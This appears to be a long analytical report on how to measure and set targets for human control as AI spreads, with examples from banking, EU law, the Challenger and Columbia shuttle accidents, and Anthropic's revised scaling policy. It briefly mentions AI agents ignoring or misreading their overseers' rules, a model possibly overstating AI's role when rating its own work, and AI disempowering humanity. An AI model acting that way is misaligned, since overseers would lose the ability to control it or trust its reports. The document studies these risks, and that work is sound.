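The programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted a cut of nearly 40%.

The 19% slowdown in METR's trial is not a general measure of AI's effect. The uncertainty range ran from 2% to 39%, the programmers knew their large and complex projects very well, and much better AI tools have since replaced those of early 2025. In an earlier trial at Google, Paradis, Grey and colleagues gave 96 engineers the same task and estimated that AI saved about 21% of their time, though with a wide margin of error (*How much does AI impact development speed?*, 2024). They warned that the result might not hold for other tools or later dates. The mistaken beliefs of the programmers in METR's trial are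 more relevant here. Without a comparison group, researchers would have had to rely on the programmers' impressions, which were wrong about whether AI had helped at all.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. The original programmers now took 18% less time with AI (range: 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (range: 15% less to 9% more). But METR (2026) considers these figures unreliable, mainly because more programmers refused to take part in a trial that would make them do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed also said they had held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One participant completed none of the tasks that the coin toss had assigned to be done without AI.

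For example, suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take four hours without AI. With AI, five still take four hours and the other five take one, which reduces her total from 40 hours to 25, or by 37.5%. If she keeps the five tasks that AI speeds up out of the trial, the researchers will find that AI saves no time. Tossing the coin more often won't help, because it can only assign the tasks she submits. If everyone eventually refuses to do any task without AI, there will be no comparison group.

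METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to accept the inconvenience. Higher pay and shorter trials might bring some of them back. METR is also considering setting the tasks itself, or assigning each programmer to work either entirely with AI or entirely without it. That would stop people from holding back particular tasks but might put off even more programmers. In May 2026 METR published a survey in which technical workers estimated that AI had roughly doubled their value to their employers, according to TBS Graduates' *The rise of AI-dependent developers could create a bigger problem*. Self-reports of this kind were very misleading in the first trial.

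### Nobody is unaffected

A trial with full cooperation would still miss much of AI's effect on a society, because AI also affects people who don't use it. Suppose people used to read 80 of every 100 job applications. Chatbots then make it easy to send out hundreds, and employers respond by filtering them with software. Now people read only 20 of every 100, whether or not the applicant used a chatbot. A researcher who compares the two kinds of applicant will find no difference in how often their applications are read by a person, even though AI has lowered that rate for both.

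More generally, let $Y(a,A)$ be a person's influence, where $a$ is 1 if she uses AI and 0 if she doesn't, and $A$ is the share of other people who use it. The full effect on a user is

$$Y(1,A)-Y(0,0)=\big[Y(1,A)-Y(0,A)\big]+\big[Y(0,A)-Y(0,0)\big].$$

A trial can measure the first bracket, which is zero in the example. The second bracket is the effect of AI on people who don't use it. To measure that, researchers would need an otherwise identical society in which nobody used AI. Banks without AI can't stand in for that society if they have cut their complaints staff to compete with AI-run rivals, and even countries that adopt AI late will import goods, news and software from early adopters.

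The estimate also becomes weaker each year. As more organisations adopt AI, those that haven't are likely to be increasingly unusual, and once the last one adopts it, staggered adoption can no longer provide a comparison. West and colleagues foresee the same problem with forests, where a long project may outlast its control sites.

Extrapolation doesn't need a comparison group, but its errors grow with time. In the earlier example of an indicator that falls by 2% a year, the possible AI-free values are about 5 points apart after five years and 22 after thirty, even if the decline without AI is steady. By 2050, a world without AI would have had different inventions, companies and elections, and researchers would have to guess which of these mattered.

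### What smaller comparisons can show

These problems are less serious if researchers ask about one decision or one institution. Young and colleagues used this kind of partial counterfactual for 16 conservation programmes, estimating how each species would be doing if the programme had never existed but everything else, including other conservation work, had stayed the same. They found that seven of the programmes had already had an effect. One, a reintroduction programme, had brought the scimitar-horned oryx, previously extinct in the wild, back to part of its range.

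A bank could similarly test one procedure while leaving the rest of the world as it is. It might have officers decide a random half of 3,000 loan applications before seeing the software's recommendation and the other half after seeing it. If officers disagreed with the software in 20% of the first group and 5% of the second, showing them the recommendation first would have removed three quarters of their disagreements. The margin of error on the 15-point difference would be about 2 points if the applications were independent of one another.

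This trial would give the bank an estimate of how much this procedure affects officers' independent judgement, and a reason to consider changing the order. It wouldn't show whose decisions were better, since officers may change their minds for good reasons. It also wouldn't show how they would have judged the applications if they had never worked with AI.

Larger institutions could test more than a single step. A government department introducing software to handle appeals could choose at random which offices receive it first. Until the last office receives it, the department could compare how often people get a wrong refusal reversed in offices with and without the software. Random order would prevent managers from starting with the offices where results were already improving. The department would have to plan this before every office had the software.

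Estimates of partial effects don't necessarily add up to the total effect. Young and colleagues assessed two programmes for the California condor, one that breeds the birds and one that supports their release in Baja California. Because the programmes' work overlapped, their separate contributions added up to more than the effect of all conservation on the species.

The same can happen with human influence. Suppose a bank customer could once appeal either to her branch or to an ombudsman, and each would have corrected the same 40 of every 100 mistakes. AI systems then replace both and correct none of these mistakes. Bringing people back at either place alone would restore 40 corrections. Adding the two estimates gives a loss of 80, when the real loss is 40.

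Partial estimates can also miss a loss completely. Suppose a correction requires an officer to reopen the case and a manager to approve the change, and software has replaced both. Restoring only one of these people would produce no corrections. A researcher who tested the two replacements separately would therefore conclude that neither had any effect, although together they had deprived customers of all 40 corrections.

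## How much human control should an indicator aim for?

The bank needs a normative target to decide how often officers ought to disagree with the software's recommendations, and whether it is enough for a person to be able to change 45% of lending decisions. A trial could show how much the recommendations influence officers, but it could not answer the first question, and even a complete record of the past could not answer the second.

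A past level of human control shows only how much control people had, and some AI-run systems have no past level. For example, if a bank launches overdrafts that software grants in under a second, there is no earlier year in which staff handled them.

A trend can't show how much control is sufficient either. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes a gap between what AI systems can do and people's capacity to understand, restrain and interrupt them. The gap may widen and still leave an adequate margin, or it may stay the same for years at a size that is already unsafe. Nobody can calculate this gap because its two sides have no agreed units, but the same reasoning applies to measurable indicators.

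The argument for a historical level is that people can check it. Two auditors who disagree about how much control customers deserve can still agree, from the case files, that customers got 60 of every 100 wrong decisions corrected in 2019. A historical level is also harder to redefine than a target. A bank that has promised to correct at least 60 but corrects only 58 can decide that 55 is adequate now that the software has improved. To lower a historical baseline, it would have to change the base year or the definition, which auditors could spot.

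This is a good reason to publish the historical series next to any target, but a weaker reason to do without a target. A bank that treats its 2019 level as the standard has already chosen a target without explaining why that level is enough.

### Two conditions for control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where many governments supported the principle before anyone had worked out what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed two necessary conditions for it in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They start by observing that being "in the loop" is not enough, because someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on takes part in a process without controlling it.

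Their first condition, tracking, requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on them. If those reasons or facts had been different, the system would have behaved differently. They give the example of software that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It gave the right answers, but only because most of the wolves stood in snow, so it would have classified a husky in snow as a wolf.

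A bank could test tracking by changing one fact in copies of old applications. Raising an applicant's income should change some decisions, and changing her name should change none. If the directors decide to stop penalising people who have recently moved house, the decisions on those applicants should change too.

The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use, and commanders who accept the responsibility but overestimate the weapon. None of them meets both parts, even though they meant no harm. The same could happen between a company that sells lending software and the manager who buys it.

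Neither condition requires a person to approve each decision, and neither sets a level of control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that designers still have to establish whose reasons count and how reliably the system must respond to them. They also accept that a system can be under meaningful control and still serve bad ends, such as an unlawful attack that a commander intended. Lending software that did what a lender's directors wanted might therefore satisfy both conditions while customers had no influence. An indicator of human influence would have to include customers among the people whose reasons count.

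Approving each decision is less practical with AI agents, which carry out long series of actions on their own. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) imagine the head of a research group whose agent handles dozens of messages an hour. She would gain little by delegating if she had to approve every reply, but she might notice harm too late if she looked only at overall patterns. They propose that she set out in advance rules, values and the conditions under which the agent should consult her, then inspect its records and revise the rules.

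On this view, an indicator that counted only individually approved decisions could put her control near zero when it was substantial. But the approach can fail if she leaves something out of the rules, if the agent misinterprets or ignores them, or if her inspection misses the problem. Baum and colleagues offer a philosophical account and don't test how well people control agents this way, so an auditor shouldn't credit someone with control just because she has written rules. The auditor could change a rule and see whether the agent's behaviour changes.

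### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act treats software that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Its oversight duties for such software have been postponed to December 2027. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. The provider must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

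Article 14 requires oversight to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", but it gives a number in only one case. When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as a face, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. This rule has exceptions for policing and border control. For loans, Article 14 sets no minimum time for reviewing each file and no minimum share of decisions that a person must review. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it remains hard to define when oversight is "effective", let alone test for it.

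Article 14 also has a narrower purpose than an indicator of human influence, because it aims to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It would require little oversight of a system that posed little such risk, however much influence people had lost.

Data protection law comes closer to addressing whether a person could have changed the outcome. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. A bank that relies on the contract or consent exception must let the customer obtain human intervention, give her side and contest the decision.

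European data protection authorities said in guidance finalised in 2018 that a decision still falls under Article 22 if human involvement is only a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. This makes it harder for a lender to avoid the rule by having an employee confirm whatever the score implies. But Article 22 applies to one decision at a time and doesn't specify how many of a bank's decisions should be open to human judgement.

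The rule may also change. The European Commission has proposed loosening it. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian employees' interests in Brussels, calls the current rule a general ban. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the digital rights group EDRi welcomed a draft from the member governments that appeared to drop the Commission's change. According to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, the governments have since agreed on a negotiating position on the wider package, but talks can't begin until the European Parliament has one too.

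### Scales of human involvement

Setting a target for human control requires a scale. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao et al., 2025) introduced the Human Agency Scale, which has five levels of human involvement in a task. The lending examples in this section are invented.

| Level | Human involvement | Example in lending |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | AI does the task alone | Software grants an overdraft |
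| H2 | AI needs a little human input | An officer answers one query about an applicant |
| H3 | Person and AI work as equal partners | An officer and the software assess a mortgage together |
| H4 | AI needs substantial human input to succeed | An officer judges a new business with AI's help |
| H5 | AI can't do the task without continuous human involvement | An officer negotiates with a family in debt |

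Shao and her co-authors asked 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations how much human involvement they wanted in tasks from their own jobs, and asked AI experts how much those tasks required. Equal partnership was the most common preference in 47 occupations. On nearly half of the tasks, workers wanted more human involvement than the experts thought necessary.

A target based on what AI can't yet do would therefore often be lower than one based on what workers want. It would also fall each time AI improved, and AI has become much more capable since the experts gave their ratings in early 2025. The workers' answers aren't an ideal target either, because workers have an interest in keeping their jobs and the survey didn't ask the people affected by their decisions.

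The levels are ranks, so averaging them can mislead. An average of 3 could mean that every task is an equal partnership, or that AI does half the tasks alone and people do the other half. A minimum share of tasks at H3 or above would be clearer. Even then, the scale measures people's involvement in the work, not their power over the result. For example, an officer might spend an hour gathering documents for a decision that she has no authority to change.

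In September 2026, Anthropic published an index that uses levels of automation to measure AI's part in Anthropic's research and development. The company reported that its model Claude "leads" 26% of this work, up from under 1% in February. "Leads" is the fourth level, at which people still supervise. Someone who sets the aim and can reject the result may keep a great deal of influence, so the figure doesn't mean that people have lost control of 26% of the research.

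Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models to make the ratings, and a model could overstate the part that AI played. However, a constant error of this kind can't explain the rise, because a model that wrongly rated Claude as leading 10% of the remaining work would have reported roughly 10% in February. An error that grew as the work or the rating model changed could explain it. Outside reviewers could check the ratings by scoring a random sample of projects from both months without seeing the model's answers.

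Anthropic's index has no target, and its scale doesn't imply one. Someone would still have to decide whether 26% is too much and what people must be able to do when Claude leads.

### From a past state to a safe limit

Environmental scientists have tried to derive targets of this kind. In 2009, Johan Rockström and his co-authors proposed planetary boundaries, limits on human disturbance of nine processes that keep the Earth's condition stable. They used the Holocene as their historical reference. It covers the roughly 11,700 years since the last ice age, during which farming and cities developed.

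Rockström and his co-authors set the boundary for atmospheric carbon dioxide at 350 parts per million, above the Holocene level of about 280 before industrialisation. They drew on evidence from the much more distant past, which suggested that the planet had been largely free of ice until carbon dioxide fell to about 450 parts per million, give or take 100. They chose the cautious end of that range, which the atmosphere passed in the late 1980s.

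The past state is one set of conditions in which people have done well, and the evidence on ice suggests where serious danger might begin. The team acknowledged that choosing the cautious end is a judgement about how much risk to accept. Someone who accepted more risk could use the same evidence to defend 450.

The method works less well where damage increases smoothly. José Montoya, Ian Donohue and Stuart Pimm argued in 2018 that there was no good evidence of a global tipping point for biodiversity, and that a boundary could encourage people to think that losses short of it were safe. Human influence over a whole society may have the same problem. No society has handed its decisions to AI before, so researchers have no earlier case to show them where danger begins. A single institution is easier to test, because researchers can vary how much control people have and see what goes wrong.

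### Oversight in name only

People could meet any target for human control while controlling very little. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 government policies and concluded that people are generally unable to provide the oversight these policies require. He argues that such policies can even do harm, because they make faulty software seem acceptable and shift the blame for its mistakes onto the people nominally in charge.

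Experiments support his doubts. Thomas Dratsch and his co-authors (2023) had 27 radiologists classify mammograms, X-ray images of the breast, with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. Even they often failed to reject wrong suggestions, though they had full authority to do so.

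Telling people about automation bias may not help much. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law puts too much responsibility on software providers and doesn't adequately address how a system's design and the setting it's used in cause the bias. A loan officer with five minutes per file can know that she relies too much on the software and still have no time to do otherwise. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI may eventually operate too fast, and on too large and complex a scale, for close oversight to work.

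These objections are strong against counting signatures but weaker against targets in general. A bank could instead put known mistakes into copies of old files and set a minimum share that officers must catch. Green proposes that institutions justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that their proposed form of oversight works, and submit both to democratic review. An institution could hardly produce that evidence without a measure of success.

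### Gaming the target

People may also change the records instead of what the records describe. English ambulance services once had a target of reaching 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood reported in 2006 that, according to inspectors, about a third of services had "corrected" some response times to bring them under the limit.

Bank officers could meet a target for minutes per file by leaving files open while they did something else. They could meet a target for how often they overrule the software by overruling it on trivial points, such as the date of the first payment. Planted mistakes are harder to game, though officers may learn to recognise them.

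Outside auditors can reduce gaming by choosing files at random and changing the kinds of mistake they plant. Managers will also have less reason to cheat if their pay doesn't depend on the result. These measures won't eliminate gaming, but a historical baseline doesn't prevent it either, since a manager who wants to look as good as in 2019 has the same reasons to adjust the figures.

### Better decisions or more control

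More human control can also make decisions worse. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Working together tended to improve results where people were better than the AI and worsen them where the AI was better. A target that made officers review every loan could therefore lead to more mistakes, or more discrimination if the officers were prejudiced.

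One reply is that these experiments generally had a correct answer, whereas the right lending decision depends partly on whom the bank wants to serve and how much risk it should take. People also need some control in case the software fails in untested conditions. This is a reason to keep the ability to intervene, but not to have an officer second-guess every accurate calculation. Where officers make individual decisions worse, the bank could have people control the rules and appeals instead. It should report decision quality separately from the amount of human control.

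People will still disagree about who should have that control. Officers may want discretion, customers may want a right of appeal, and directors may want software that follows their instructions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that people who accept the tracking condition can still disagree about whether a system meets it, because they disagree about which norms the system should follow.

Measurement won't resolve this disagreement, but the parties can agree on a minimum without agreeing on an ideal. Many people who disagree about how much discretion officers should have might accept that anyone refused a mortgage should be able to reach a person who can reverse the decision. A regulator could set that minimum after hearing from customers and staff, and let the bank decide how far to exceed it.

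### A target for the bank's loans

For the bank's share of decisions that a person could have changed, "at least 60%" would not be a usable target, because the bank could meet it by reviewing small, easy loans and leaving every mortgage to software. A target has to specify at least these things:

| What to specify | One possible choice |
|---|---|
| Which decisions count | All refusals, including those at the first online check |
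| Whose judgement counts | A trained officer's, with a right of appeal for the customer |
| What the officer needs | The full file, authority to reverse the decision and enough time |
| What shows that it works | Officers catch at least 75% of planted mistakes |
| For whom it must hold | Each main group of customers, not only the average |
| What happens after a failure | The bank stops automatic refusals until it passes again |
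| Who may change the target | The regulator, with published reasons |

The bank can set "enough time" in much the same way as scientists set a planetary boundary. Its two officers now have less than five minutes for each of its 40,000 yearly decisions. Suppose the bank tests them with 200 planted mistakes at each of several speeds, and they catch 82% at twenty minutes per file, 78% at ten, 55% at five and 20% at two. Oversight seems to get much worse somewhere between ten minutes and five, so the cautious choice is ten. That is far less than the two hours officers could once spend, but about twice what they have now.

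Reviewing all 40,000 decisions at ten minutes each would take about 6,700 hours a year, more than four officers could do. If a quarter of the decisions are refusals, reviewing only those would take about 1,700 hours, which the two current officers could easily manage.

The bank would then meet its target with 25% of its decisions open to human judgement, down from 90% at the start. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the human judgement was for. If it mainly protected people from wrongful refusal, much of that protection would remain. But nobody would be checking whether the software lent people more than they could repay, and officers would no longer influence which kinds of business got credit in their town. Addressing these concerns would require a further target for approvals, or for who sets the software's rules.

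A target for refusals also gives the bank a reason to reduce formal refusals. Its website could tell people they are unlikely to qualify, so they give up before applying. The table therefore includes the first online check.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that delegation alone isn't disempowerment, since people may still be able to revise the arrangement or replace the system. The bank could also set a target for this, such as being able, within a month, to make all its mortgage decisions without the software, and test it with a yearly drill. The bank could meet its target for refusals every year and still fail the drill because the last officers who knew how to assess a mortgage had retired.

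## Why do organisations lower their own standards, and can law prevent it?

Suppose the bank requires its loan officers to catch 75% of planted mistakes, and one year they catch only 73%. No customer has complained, so the directors accept the result. The next year the officers catch 71%, and the directors compare that with 73% instead of 75%. If the directors accept any result within 2 points of the previous year's, the standard can fall to 55% in ten years without anyone approving a large change.

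The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this kind of process the normalization of deviance. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (Vaughan, 2015; first published in 1996) traces it through the years before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger.

### Burned seals on the space shuttle

The shuttle's two booster rockets were built from steel segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint, with the second ring as a backup. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, neither NASA nor its contractor, Morton Thiokol, expected hot gas even to touch the rings. But in a 1977 test the joints opened slightly under pressure when they should have closed. Leon Ray, a NASA engineer, wrote that leaving the design unchanged would be unacceptable. Thiokol's engineers doubted that the movement would cause serious problems, and NASA did not redesign the joint.

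In November 1981, on the shuttle's second flight, gas burned 0.053 inches (1.3 millimetres) into one of the rings. No one reported the damage at NASA's top-level review before the next flight. As more rings came back damaged, NASA and Thiokol raised the amount of damage they considered acceptable.

Vaughan found the same cycle repeatedly. Engineers noticed a sign of danger, officially acknowledged it, reviewed the evidence and formally accepted the risk, and then NASA launched. Each review started from what the previous one had accepted. Engineers came to expect damage that the original design ruled out, and when it recurred they took it as a sign that they understood the joint.

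The 1981 burn was the deepest that inspectors ever found on a first ring in that type of joint, so the damage did not get steadily worse with each flight. The bigger change was in how people classified such burns. In January 1985, after three unusually cold nights, hot gas got past a first ring and reached the second. Engineers wanted data on how cold affected the rings, but according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the work had low priority, partly because such cold seemed unlikely to return to Florida.

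When the cold returned a year later, Thiokol's engineers advised against launching below 53°F (12°C), but Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* notes that they had too little data to persuade NASA's managers. Thiokol's managers then reversed the advice. The officials who made the final decision did not know about the original advice or the recent trouble with the rings. On 28 January 1986 a joint leaked, and Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

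NASA accepted the risk openly, in formal reviews, though Astronomy's claim that it followed every prescribed procedure seems a little generous, given the burn that went unreported in 1982. People recorded each decision but lost track of how far they had moved from the original design.

### Foam on the fuel tank

NASA repeated the pattern with the foam insulation on the shuttle's fuel tank. The specification allowed essentially no debris from the critical part of the tank, because even a light blow could damage the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. After the first flight in 1981, NASA had to replace more than 300 tiles. But the shuttle had landed safely, and staff gradually came to regard foam strikes as a maintenance problem.

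Some of the largest pieces came from a foam ramp near where the shuttle was attached to the tank. NASA classed the first known loss there, in 1983, as an anomaly, which it had to resolve before the next launch. It closed the case after workers repaired the tiles, without correcting the cause of the foam loss. After another loss in 1992, one office called the damage an accepted risk and another said the foam loss was not a safety issue.

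In October 2002 the ramp lost another large piece of foam. Managers had classed every earlier loss they knew of as an anomaly, but they did not class this one that way. They asked instead for an explanation, due after the next launch, and then postponed the deadline until after the following one, which was Columbia's, in January 2003. During that launch, foam from the same ramp broke a hole in Columbia's wing. Sixteen days later, hot gas entered the hole during re-entry and destroyed the shuttle, killing its crew of seven.

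NASA labelled problems "in-family" if they fell within its past experience. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board compared that experience to an elastic waistband that stretched to hold each larger deviation. The specification against debris stayed in force, so NASA lowered its standard only in practice.

The two accidents support Vaughan's theory less strongly than they seem to, because they are not independent evidence. According to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), she largely wrote the chapter of the Columbia report that compares them. People also studied these decisions because they ended in disaster. Organisations probably accept many anomalies that never cause an accident, and hardly anyone investigates those.

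### When a lower standard is justified

Sometimes people relax a standard because they have learned something. Aircraft engineers, for example, once hoped to keep certain parts free of cracks. They came to accept small cracks because they had measured how fast cracks grow, so airlines could inspect each part often enough to find a crack before it became dangerous.

NASA's engineers had much weaker evidence. The Columbia board found that they understood what was happening to the seals and the foam but never why. They relied heavily on the fact that the shuttle kept coming back. If the chance of disaster on each flight is $p$, the chance of $n$ safe flights in a row is

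$$(1-p)^n.$$

Challenger was lost on the shuttle's 25th flight. Even if each flight had carried a 12% chance of disaster, the first 24 would have had about a 5% chance of all ending safely. The record of foam losses was even weaker evidence of safety. The ramp had lost foam at least six times before Columbia's last flight, and even if 39% of such losses destroyed the shuttle, six in a row would have about a 5% chance of being harmless.

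One way to tell learning from normalization is to ask whether the evidence for a new criterion would have convinced the people who set the old one, given what they wanted to prevent. This test compares every revision with the original purpose rather than with the last revision. The revised criterion for aircraft cracks passes, because designers wanted wings that wouldn't break, and measurements of crack growth help achieve that. The revised criterion for foam fails. Engineers admitted after the first flight that they would have found it difficult to clear Columbia for launch if they had known how much debris to expect, and one safe landing did little to address that concern.

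The test is easy to apply in hindsight. To use it before a disaster, an organisation has to record why it set each criterion and decide in advance which results would make it tighten the criterion again.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Several AI developers publish policies on what they will do as their models become more dangerous. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures could not keep up. Anthropic dropped this commitment in version 3.0 of the policy on 24 February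 2026.

Anthropic (2026) said it wanted to keep what had worked in the policy and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports competition as a further reason, citing an executive who told TIME magazine that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The worry is that if a careful company stops and the others don't, less careful companies will build the most powerful models.

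Critics doubted that flexible judgement could replace fixed thresholds. Chris Painter of METR, the organisation that ran the trials with programmers, told TIME that without such thresholds danger might build up slowly, with no single moment that set off an alarm. Vaughan's account of the O-rings describes a similar gradual build-up.

But the officials who launched Challenger didn't know the recent history of the seals, whereas Anthropic published its new policy with a date and reasons, so anyone could object. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also added a roadmap for safety work, risk reports and provisions for outside review, which could make it easier to notice if the company's standards fall in practice.

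The revision does worse when judged by the original policy's purpose. According to GovAI, the safeguards in the 2023 policy were meant to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. The speed of Anthropic's competitors is no evidence that a model without those safeguards has become less dangerous, so the change doesn't count as learning about the risk. It may still have been the right strategy, if a pause by one company would have achieved nothing. But a promise that depends on competitors can weaken when everyone becomes less careful, just as a relative poverty line can fall when everyone becomes poorer.

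Anthropic had also widened the exceptions before it dropped the pledge. The 2023 version allowed looser rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing recklessly towards catastrophe. The October 2024 version added that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. In April 2025 OpenAI adopted a similar exception, which required it to announce any such change publicly. Anthropic's 2026 policy looks like a smaller change when compared with the version just before it than with the 2023 version.

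Announced revisions can therefore add up just as unnoticed ones can. By July 2026, Anthropic had issued four more versions, up to version 3.4. It links to a marked-up comparison with the previous text for most recent versions, but not for 3.0. A second comparison, always with the 2023 text, would help readers see how much the policy had changed in total.

### Laws against going backwards

Anthropic's policy is voluntary, so the company could withdraw a pledge it no longer agreed with. Governments can change their own laws too, but some constitutions, treaties and statutes limit how far they can reduce protection.

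| Rule | What the present is compared with | What the rule forbids |
|---|---|---|
| Article 23 of the Belgian constitution ("standstill") | The law in force before the change | A significant reduction in protection without reasonable justification |
| Non-regression principle in France's Environmental Code | The rules in force before the change | Regulations that reduce environmental protection, judged by current scientific knowledge |
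| UN covenant on economic, social and cultural rights | Protection before the measure | Deliberate steps backwards that a government can't fully justify |
| The EU Court's *Repubblika* judgment | Protection of the rule of law when the country joined the EU | Changes to national law that reduce this protection |
| EU–UK trade agreement | Labour and environmental protection on 31 December 2020 | Weakening it in a way that affects trade or investment |
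| EU duty not to let waters deteriorate | The condition of the water before the project | A fall of one class in any element, or any further decline in an element already in the lowest class |

In December 2025, Belgium's Constitutional Court applied the Belgian rule to annul a two-year delay to limits on polluting vehicles in Brussels (Cour constitutionnelle, *Arrêt n° 174/2025*, 2025). The region had planned to ban Euro 5 diesel cars, most of them at least nine years old, and some much older petrol cars from January 2025. In October 2024, its parliament tried to postpone the ban, but worded the law so badly that it changed nothing. In March 2025, it passed a second law, which retroactively allowed the cars back until the end of 2026.

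The regional parliament argued that nobody had lost any protection, because the authorities had never enforced the new limits. The Court replied that the limits had legally taken effect on 1 January, whatever officials had believed. It found the reduction in protection significant, partly because of an official report that the vehicle restrictions had cut nitrogen oxide emissions by 36% and soot emissions by 65% between 2018 and 2023. Some of that fall would probably have happened anyway as people replaced old cars, but the Court did not try to estimate how much.

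The Court then rejected the region's reasons. The parliament wanted to protect poorer households but had no evidence that they owned most of the older cars. It could have exempted people in difficulty instead of letting everyone keep driving, especially since poorer residents were also more vulnerable to the pollution. The Court was also not persuaded by the fact that Flanders had postponed its own limits and Wallonia had abolished them. Pointing to the neighbouring regions resembles Anthropic's argument about competitors, but Brussels could improve much of its own air whatever its neighbours did, while a pause by one AI company would not protect anyone from models that others built.

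French law has included a principle of "constant improvement" in environmental protection since 2016. In December 2017 the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, struck down parts of a decree that exempted some leisure projects, including small motor sport tracks, from any environmental assessment. The court accepted that the government could replace automatic assessments with case-by-case decisions on whether one was needed, but ruled that it could exempt a type of project completely only if such projects were unlikely to have notable effects on the environment or health.

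The UN covenant has a committee that hears complaints from individuals. In 2017 it upheld one from a Madrid couple whom the authorities had evicted with their two small children. The regional government had sold nearly 3,000 public homes to a private company during the economic crisis. The committee concluded that Spain had not convincingly explained why it needed to reduce social housing just when more people depended on it.

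In *Repubblika* (2021), a Maltese association challenged the prime minister's power over the appointment of judges. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that member countries may not reduce their protection of the rule of law after joining. Malta joined in 2004 and added a committee to vet candidates in 2016. The Court considered this an improvement, so Malta had not reduced its protection. Later in 2021, the Court applied the same principle when it ruled against Poland over disciplinary rules for judges.

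No panel appears to have ruled yet on whether Britain or the EU has broken their trade agreement's promises not to weaken protection. A ruling under a different treaty suggests that such a breach might be hard to prove. In 2017 a panel found that Guatemala had failed to enforce court orders protecting dozens of workers, but the United States still lost its complaint because it could not show that enough of these failures had affected trade.

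The water rule has the most precise test. In a 2015 case about plans to deepen the River Weser in Germany for larger ships, the Court of Justice ruled that a river's condition counts as worse if a single element, such as fish, falls in class, even if the river's overall class does not. Unless an exception applies, governments must refuse permission for projects that would cause such a fall.

### What these rules miss

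All of these rules can preserve a poor starting point. If a country has little social housing, a ban on regression doesn't require it to build more. In *Repubblika*, Malta could satisfy the ban on regression just by doing no worse than in 2004, although it also had to meet the EU's separate minimum standard for independent judges. A ban can also discourage improvements, since a government that can't easily withdraw a generous measure may hesitate to try it.

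A minimum standard would solve the first problem but not the second. Governments can reduce the second by introducing a measure for a trial period with a stated end date. Allowing trials would also give governments an easy way to avoid the ban, so a court would need to check that they really intended a trial.

Under the Belgian rule, a court compares each new reduction in protection with the current law, which includes any earlier lawful reductions. If the court treated any loss below 5% as insignificant, a government could cut protection by 4% ten times and lawfully remove about a third of it, since $0.96^{10}$ is about 0.66. The EU–UK agreement prevents this by using a fixed date as its baseline, but it doesn't protect improvements that either side has made since 2020.

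Judges also leave governments a lot of room. A Belgian government can win by showing either that the loss is small or that it had a good reason, and for a long time the Constitutional Court usually accepted one or the other. The Brussels judgment shows that the rule can still constrain governments. Another such ruling came in 2026, when the Court annulled a law that had removed financial assistance as an exceptional alternative to places in asylum centres, according to Belga News Agency's *Constitutional Court effectively cancels measure to reform asylum reception*. VIVAT International's *Protecting Human Dignity* (2026) reports that the Court considered this a significant and unjustified reduction in protection.

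In France, the non-regression principle doesn't bind Parliament. In 2020 the Constitutional Council let Parliament allow banned insecticides on sugar beet again until 2023. When the Council struck down a broader exemption in 2025, it relied on the constitution's environmental charter. Similarly, the UN committee can tell a government that it has breached the covenant but can't force it to act.

A victory in court may change less than the judgment suggests. After the Brussels ruling, the government gave drivers three months without fines, and a new government then set a single fine of €350, according to La Libre (2026).

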